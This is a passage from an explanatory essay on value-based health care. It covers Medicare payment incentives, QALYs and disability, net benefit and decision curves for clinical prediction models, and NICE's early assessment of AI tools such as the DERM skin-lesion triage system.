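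Eric Roberts and colleagues (2018) found that a similar programme for doctors' practices, the Value-Based Payment Modifier, had no detectable effect on deaths, avoidable hospital stays or spending, and that it penalised practices partly for having poorer and sicker patients. Performance payments for home nursing have had better results. Medicare tested them in nine randomly chosen states from 2016, and reported that home health agencies' quality scores rose by 4.6% and spending fell by an average of $141 million a year. However, the same scores determined the payments, so some of the increase may not reflect better care.

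Accountable care organisations are groups of doctors, sometimes with hospitals, that take responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a set of patients. A group that spends less than a benchmark and meets quality standards keeps part of the savings. In principle, this gives doctors a reason to prevent illness as well as treat it. The quality standards matter because doctors can also save money by withholding useful care.

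Michael McWilliams and colleagues (2018) studied the first three years of Medicare's main programme. By 2015, organisations run by groups of doctors were saving Medicare $256 million a year after it paid their bonuses. In organisations that included hospitals, the bonuses cancelled out the savings. One likely reason is that a hospital loses income when it prevents an admission, while an independent group of doctors does not.

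Adam Markovitz and colleagues (2019) suspected that some of the savings came from selection. Doctors with expensive patients were more likely to leave the programme, which would make the doctors who stayed look economical. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear savings. McWilliams and colleagues replied in 2020 that changes in who took part were too small to explain their results. In 2024 the US Congressional Budget Office mostly agreed with McWilliams, concluding that organisations led by independent doctors tend to save money. But in 2023 it had estimated that Medicare's centre for testing new payment models increased federal spending by $5.4 billion between 2011 and 2020.

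There is less evidence on health. Brystana Kaufman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 42 studies of accountable care organisations and found that their patients generally had fewer hospital stays and emergency visits and received more preventive care. Only seven of the studies examined patients' experience or clinical outcomes, and these found no sign of harm. If patients are as healthy as before and their care costs less, value in Porter's sense has increased, but these studies do not show that patients live longer or feel better.

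### Value scores are proxies too

The main criticism of all these methods is that they replace one set of proxies with another. The EQ-5D has no question about fatigue, which was the main outcome of the German breast cancer trial. A tired patient may report trouble with usual activities, but one who keeps working and is exhausted every evening may not. A treatment that relieved only that exhaustion could add almost no QALYs.

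People can also manipulate value scores, or at least present them selectively. *Analysis of phase III clinical trials in metastatic NSCLC* (Servetto, Di Maio and colleagues, 2023) searched for quality-of-life results from lung cancer drug trials. Of 118 trials with quality of life as an endpoint, 37 never published the results. Quality of life did not improve in 51 of the remaining 81, and reports of industry-sponsored trials were more likely to describe these results favourably. For example, a report might say that quality of life "did not worsen", or emphasise the one symptom that improved.

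ESMO has responded with a checklist for quality-of-life data. In *Methodological and reporting standards for quality of life data*, Oosting, Barriuso and colleagues (2022) found that most of the trials they checked had no clear hypothesis about quality of life and did not correct for testing many outcomes at once. Trials published since the start of 2025 must meet all four of the checklist's main requirements to earn credit. This makes it harder to select a favourable result, but a real benefit now earns no credit if researchers measured it badly.

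Patients' ratings can be a poor basis for payment too. Medicare once rewarded hospitals partly for how well patients said staff had controlled their pain. Many doctors feared this would encourage them to prescribe addictive opioids. Medicare removed the pain questions from the payment formula, although it said it knew of no study linking the questions to opioid prescribing.

Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2020) argue in *Made to Measure* that even if measurement improves care, it changes what people think good care is, because it makes the value of some activities easy to see and the value of others harder to see. They also doubt that surveys of patients' experience do much good. In one project that gave health-care providers extensive support, only half tried to improve, and none achieved a statistically significant improvement. Staff tend to work on things that are easy to change, such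 as food and booking systems, and are quicker to question a survey's validity if its results are critical.

The usual reply is that funding decisions put a value on health whether or not anyone calculates it. If a health service pays £100,000 per QALY for one drug and refuses another that would cost £20,000 per QALY, it gives up four-fifths of the health it could have bought, even if nobody does the calculation. Stating the weights also lets people challenge them, which they cannot do with a committee's unspoken preferences. These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they do not require the committee to follow the result, and NICE's committees do consider other factors.

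How people use the answers also matters. In the symptom-reporting trials, a nurse used each patient's answers to help that patient, and nobody earned a bonus for good scores, so neither patients nor staff had much reason to distort the answers. Britain's points scheme for family doctors paid for recorded care, which gave staff a reason to mark care as done. A questionnaire that works well for finding patients who need help may therefore be a poor basis for setting a hospital's income.

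### Disability and the value of a life

The most serious moral objection to QALYs is that they undervalue the lives of disabled people. Suppose two people have fatal illnesses, and treatment would give each ten more years. One would live them at a quality weight of 0.9. The other, who has a spinal injury, would live them at 0.6. Saving the first gains 9 QALYs and saving the second gains 6, so at £35,000 per QALY the health service would pay up to £315,000 for the first and only £210,000 for the second. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987, because a person who already has the misfortune of a disability also gets a lower priority for life-saving treatment.

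NICE assesses a drug for everyone with a condition rather than choosing between individuals in this way, so it would not refuse a cancer drug to someone because of a spinal injury. This reply is weaker when the fatal illness is itself disabling. A drug that lengthens the lives of people with muscular dystrophy gains fewer QALYs than one that adds the same number of years for people who are otherwise healthy.

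Peter Singer and colleagues defended QALYs in 1995 by asking what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be disabled. They argued that people would want the health service to produce as many QALYs as possible, since that would give everyone the best prospects. This argument assumes that the quality-of-life weights are right, but disabled people often rate their own lives higher than the public does. In interviews with 153 people with serious disabilities, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) found that 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent.

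Using disabled people's own ratings would assign more value to extending their lives but less to curing their disabilities. If the weight for life with the spinal injury rose from 0.6 to 0.8, ten extra years would count as 8 QALYs instead of 6. But a treatment that repaired the injury and raised the weight to 0.9 would gain only 1 QALY over ten years, instead of 3. No single weight can reflect both that disabled people's lives are equally valuable and that treating the disability is very important.

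One alternative is to count added years and improved health separately. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses drug prices in the United States, calculates a figure that gives every added year of life the same weight, about 0.85, whatever the patient's health. The two people in the example would then each gain 8.5. But under this method, a drug that adds ten years of severe pain gets the same score as one that adds ten comfortable years. The institute therefore publishes this figure alongside the ordinary QALY result and leaves readers to weigh the two. Since 2010, American law has barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

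## Value-based assessment of prediction models and medical AI

A hospital choosing a prediction model must weigh the model's benefits against its harms, much as NICE does with a drug. Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge this. The most common value-based measure for prediction models is net benefit, which subtracts false alarms, weighted by the harm they do, from correct alerts. NICE has its own method for assessing new medical technologies, including AI, that reach hospitals before there is much evidence about them.

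### What the AUC leaves out

Developers usually report a model's AUC, which depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative surgery and a more extensive cancer operation. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a woman with a 90% risk would appear to have a risk of 0.9%, and her surgeon would advise against the cancer operation.

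Errors in predicted risks are smaller in practice, but they can still change decisions. In the same test, 23% more women had cancer than ADNEX predicted, an underestimate that the AUC could not show.

The AUC also ignores how much harm each kind of error does, even though missing an ovarian cancer is usually much worse than performing an unnecessarily extensive operation. It does not account for how the score is used, either. A model with an AUC of 0.91 is useless to a hospital that will treat everyone regardless, while one with an AUC of 0.65 may be worth having if the next step is a cheap blood test. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, no AUC therefore guarantees that a model is useful.

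### From a patient's threshold to net benefit

Suppose that treating someone who has a disease does an amount of good B, and treating someone who does not have it does an amount of harm H. For a patient whose risk of having the disease is p, treatment is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The threshold probability is the risk at which the patient would only just accept treatment. At that point the two sides are equal, so:

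H / B = p / (1 − p)

A patient with a threshold of 10% is therefore treating the harm of an unnecessary treatment as one-ninth of the benefit of a necessary one. Net benefit uses this ratio as the weight for false alarms. With n patients in total, the formula is:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who assigned a profit to each correct positive prediction and a loss to each false alarm. In medicine, people can rarely measure either amount, but the threshold requires only their ratio, which a patient can express by saying how high the risk would have to be to justify treatment.

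Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An alert finds 80 of them and also raises 200 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is:

80/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.058

This is as good as finding 58 of the patients with no false alarms. The table compares the alert with treating everyone and treating no one.

| Threshold | Follow the alert | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
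|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.006 | −0.286 | 0 |

Following the alert is slightly worse than doing nothing at a threshold of 30%, and worse than treating everyone at 2%. The alert's predictions and its AUC of 0.79 are the same in every row.

Of the 280 patients with an alert, 80 have the disease (28.6%), compared with 20 of the 720 without one (2.8%). The alert helps people whose treatment threshold lies between these two figures. Someone with a lower threshold would want treatment even without an alert, and someone with a higher one would refuse it even with an alert.

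Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, leads to a different conclusion. The alert is correct for 780 of the 1,000 patients, while classifying everyone as healthy would be correct for 900. A hospital that chose by accuracy would reject the alert and miss all 100 cases.

### Decision curves and the choice of threshold

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. If a model gives each patient a risk instead of a yes-or-no alert, raising the threshold also reduces how many people it selects for treatment. The graph normally includes curves for treating everyone and treating no one, and the best policy at any threshold is the one whose curve is highest there.

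At a threshold of 10%, which experts often recommend for ADNEX, the model selected 578 of the 894 women for the cancer operation, and 414 of them had cancer. Its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating on everyone. The difference is small for a model with such a high AUC because nearly half of the women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a fairly good policy at that threshold. Using the model would have spared 296 women an unnecessary cancer operation but missed 20 cancers. A 10% threshold counts one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so the overall gain is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers.

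Some researchers choose the threshold that maximises a statistic, such as the sum of sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the model identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model clears). Van Calster and colleagues object that this gives the two equal importance, which is almost never right in medicine. When they discussed ADNEX with clinicians from different countries, the clinicians suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%.

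*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients' preferences can differ as much as doctors'. A woman who hopes to have children may want stronger evidence of cancer before she agrees to an operation that could make her infertile. The choice should be hers, with a surgeon explaining what each outcome would involve. But when scans or operations are limited, one patient's false alarm can delay another's care, so the decision cannot rest on individual preferences alone.

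A hospital can't ask every future patient which threshold they prefer before it buys a model, but it can compare net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either simple policy at thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold. If the net benefit curves had crossed within that range, the hospital would have had to decide whose values to follow. The hospital should also choose the range before seeing the results, because otherwise a developer could choose one that makes the model look better.

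### Recommended and rejected measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) judges 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with incorrect risks can't be expected to score better than one with correct risks. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly weigh the harms of different errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

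| Measure | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Report | Shows how well the model separates people with and without the disease |
| Calibration plot | Report | Compares stated risks with how often the disease occurred |
| Net benefit with a decision curve | Report | Shows whether the model could improve decisions |
| Plot of predicted risks in people with and without the disease | Report | Shows how the model behaves |
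| Sensitivity and specificity | Optional, but only together | Either can mislead alone |
| Accuracy | Avoid | Incorrect risks can score better than correct ones |
| F1 score | Avoid | Has the same fault and ignores healthy people whom the model correctly clears |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct. It leaves out the healthy people whom a model correctly clears, so it omits most of the model's benefit from sparing people treatment. Swapping the labels "disease" and "no disease" also changes the score.

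ADNEX shows how an improper measure can mislead. The researchers corrected ADNEX's tendency to underestimate risk and then applied the same 10% threshold. The number of errors in the corrected version can be calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Original risks | Corrected risks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 7 |
| Unnecessary cancer operations | 164 | 269 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
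| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The corrected model finds 13 more cancers but leads to 105 more unnecessary operations. Someone with a threshold of 10% would accept up to 117 unnecessary operations to find 13 more cancers, so the corrected model is slightly better at that threshold. Its accuracy is ten points lower because accuracy gives an unnecessary operation the same weight as a missed cancer. A developer who relied on accuracy or F1 would have kept the uncorrected model, which understated women's risk.

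In the guidance, Van Calster and colleagues also defend the AUC against researchers who call it misleading when a disease is rare. They reply that it measures how well a model separates two groups, and that nobody should expect it to measure anything else. However, in a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call judging models by their overall AUC misleading, because this treats every threshold as equally relevant. They recommend choosing models by their average net benefit over a range of clinically sensible thresholds or by an AUC restricted to such a range.

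Van Calster and colleagues reject the restricted AUC, which might, for example, count only results with a sensitivity of at least 90%. That requirement can imply very different thresholds depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model raises. They have the better argument, because restricting the AUC does not specify how much harm a false alarm does. Both groups nevertheless want developers to report calibration and net benefit. Cabitza and colleagues say developers rarely report these at the thresholds that matter.

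### Staff time and limited capacity

The usual calculation of net benefit assumes that someone can act on every alert. Suppose the clinic with 280 alerts has time for only 100 of them and picks these at random. It will find about 29 people with the disease instead of 80, and the same model's net benefit at a threshold of 10% will fall from 0.058 to 0.021, about a third of its original value.

Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) describes a method for including such limits. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that a model's usefulness depends on its predictions, on the hospital's policy and capacity for acting on them, and on the benefits and harms of the action. For example, a model might predict missed appointments equally well for every ethnic group. The hospital could then offer transport to the patients most likely to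 miss an appointment, or double-book their slots, and these choices would affect the groups very differently.

Shah's team tested the method on a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within a year. Doctors could use it to decide whom to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what patients want if they become too ill to decide for themselves. The team estimated that a conversation with a suitable patient would save about $8,400, while one with a patient who did not need it would cost about $3,300. These figures imply a threshold:

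3,300 / (3,300 + 8,400) = 28%

The programme would therefore break even if slightly more than one in four of the selected patients were suitable. But staff are busy, and some patients go home before anyone can talk to them. The team simulated 500 hospital days with these constraints and compared hiring more hospital staff with holding some of the conversations after discharge. Following up half of the discharged patients achieved 75% of the benefit. Shah says that without the study, the hospital might have expanded its inpatient service, which was not very cost-effective.

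This result is more useful than an AUC, but it comes from a simulation, and the benefit is money saved. The conversations are also meant to give patients more control over their lives, which the savings do not measure. Shah notes that the same analysis could use patient satisfaction or the number of unwanted treatments avoided.

When capacity is scarce, the patients at highest risk are not always the ones to treat first. Suppose a hospital has one monitored bed. Without it, patient A has a 60% risk of getting worse and patient B has a 30% risk. Monitoring would reduce A's risk to 55% and B's to 10%. A rule based on risk gives the bed to A, but B would benefit four times as much.

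*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) treats patient selection as an optimisation problem, in which the hospital maximises the total expected benefit to patients without exceeding its supply of beds, tests or staff time. The paper reports that this approach produced 18–25% more benefit than choosing patients by risk, even though both used predictions with an AUC of 0.85. The advantage grew as resources became scarcer.

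Ferzana simulated an emergency department with 500 patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, and invented how ill the patients were and how much each resource would help them. One policy chose patients by the expected reduction in their risk, weighted by the severity of their illness, and the simulation scored the policies mainly on that quantity. That policy was therefore almost certain to score highest, and the size of its advantage depends on the invented patients. Ferzana presents the simulation as a demonstration of the concept rather than a realistic test. A real hospital would first have to find out how much each patient would benefit from a bed, which is usually much harder than predicting who will get worse.

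### NICE's early value assessment

NICE launched early value assessment in 2022 to give the NHS quick advice on promising medical technologies, and now calls it early-use guidance. According to NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee considers whether a technology could plausibly meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS could manage the risks of using it early. The committee can recommend use while the company gathers more evidence, restrict the technology to research, or advise against it. Because early evidence is often limited, NICE accepts surrogate outcomes and simpler economic models than it normally would when assessing a technology for routine use.

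One of the products it has assessed is DERM, an AI tool made by Skin Analytics. Dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them for urgent suspected skin cancer, but only 6% of these urgent cases turn out to be cancer. DERM examines close-up photographs of a skin lesion. If it classifies the lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the photographs. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case. Each assessment costs £30.

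NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) discusses two studies comparing DERM with dermatologists, who worked from photographs in one study and saw patients in person in the other.

| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Dermatologists using photographs | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| | | |
| DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
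| Dermatologists seeing patients | 93.8% | 77.4% |

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 suspicious lesions are cancer. On the first study's figures, DERM would miss about two more cancers than dermatologists using photographs, but raise 13 fewer false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than about seven false alarms should prefer the dermatologists. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity runs from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study does not show that DERM is as good as the dermatologists either.

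The main argument for DERM is that it could save staff time. In the example, dermatologists would look at about 300 cases instead of 1,000. NICE's committee was not sure that this would free as much time as it appears to. Many people without cancer have other skin conditions that need treatment, so they might move from the urgent queue to the routine one. At two NHS trusts, human reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had proposed. Such reviews may catch some missed cancers, but they also use the staff time the tool is supposed to save.

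There was also little evidence about people with dark skin. One study had no participants with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%. In May 2025 NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years on condition that the company collects more evidence, services monitor its accuracy, and a health professional also checks the lesions of people with black or brown skin. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged.

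NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), which NICE has since updated, identifies two essential evidence gaps: how DERM affects workload and patients' route through care, and how accurate it is in people with black or brown skin. It suggests comparing services that use DERM with services that do not, or the same service before and after introducing it, but does not propose a randomised trial. The data to collect include appointments, biopsies, costs and time to diagnosis, but not survival or quality of life. The listed measures are reasonable for a tool that sorts referrals, but they are proxies for patients' health.

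It is also uncertain whether companies will produce good evidence. By May 2025, NICE had published 21 early value assessments and recommended further evidence collection in 19 of them. In *NICE's early value assessment*, Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), whose university group carries out assessments for NICE, fear that companies will ignore requests for data or provide weak studies, as some drug companies have done under similar agreements. NICE can withdraw its guidance, but there are no agreed quality standards for the data. By the time NICE withdraws it, the NHS may also have spent money on training and computer systems that it can't recover.

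The approach is still a sensible compromise for a tool whose risks the NHS can limit, because refusing every product without long-term results would also delay useful ones. It works only if NICE is prepared to withdraw a product that hospitals already rely on. The number of AI tools under assessment is growing. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that draft guidance published in December recommends five of them for NHS radiology services.

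### What net benefit takes for granted

Net benefit depends on the label. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose that 50 of the 200 apparent false alarms were for people with undiagnosed disease. The alert would then have found 130 cases and raised 150 false alarms. At a threshold of 30%, its true net benefit would be 0.066 instead of −0.006, so the faulty records would make a useful alert look slightly harmful. A label that measures the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness, would also distort the result.

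Cabitza and colleagues argue that such problems are common because many diagnoses depend on one expert's interpretation. They recommend using several experts and recording their uncertainty. The study that compared DERM with dermatologists seeing patients relied on a single dermatologist's opinion of whether a lesion was cancer if it had not been biopsied.

The formula also assumes that treatment does as much good as the person who chose the threshold believed. If it does only half as much, the 80 correct alerts in the original example count as 40, and the net benefit at a threshold of 10% falls from 0.058 to 0.018. If the treatment does nothing for people with the disease, only the harm from false alarms remains, and the net benefit is −0.022. Self-fulfilling predictions can increase net benefit, because a prediction of death counts as correct when the patient dies after doctors withhold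 treatment.

A decision curve shows whether a model would improve decisions if the label and the assumed effects of treatment are right. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need a randomised trial or a sound causal analysis, such as Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of emergency shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer.

NICE restricted AI software for reading chest X-rays to research. NICE's *Information for the public* explains that it was unclear how well the software identified signs of cancer, or whether lung cancer patients got a diagnosis sooner when it moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, though that seems plausible.

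Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports on a trial of this approach. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 days without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The median wait for an urgent CT scan was six days with AI and seven without. Reading an X-ray sooner may make little difference if most of the delay comes later. It also cannot help patients whose cancer is missed on the X-ray. When both the AI and the radiologist missed it, the median wait for a diagnosis was 177 days.
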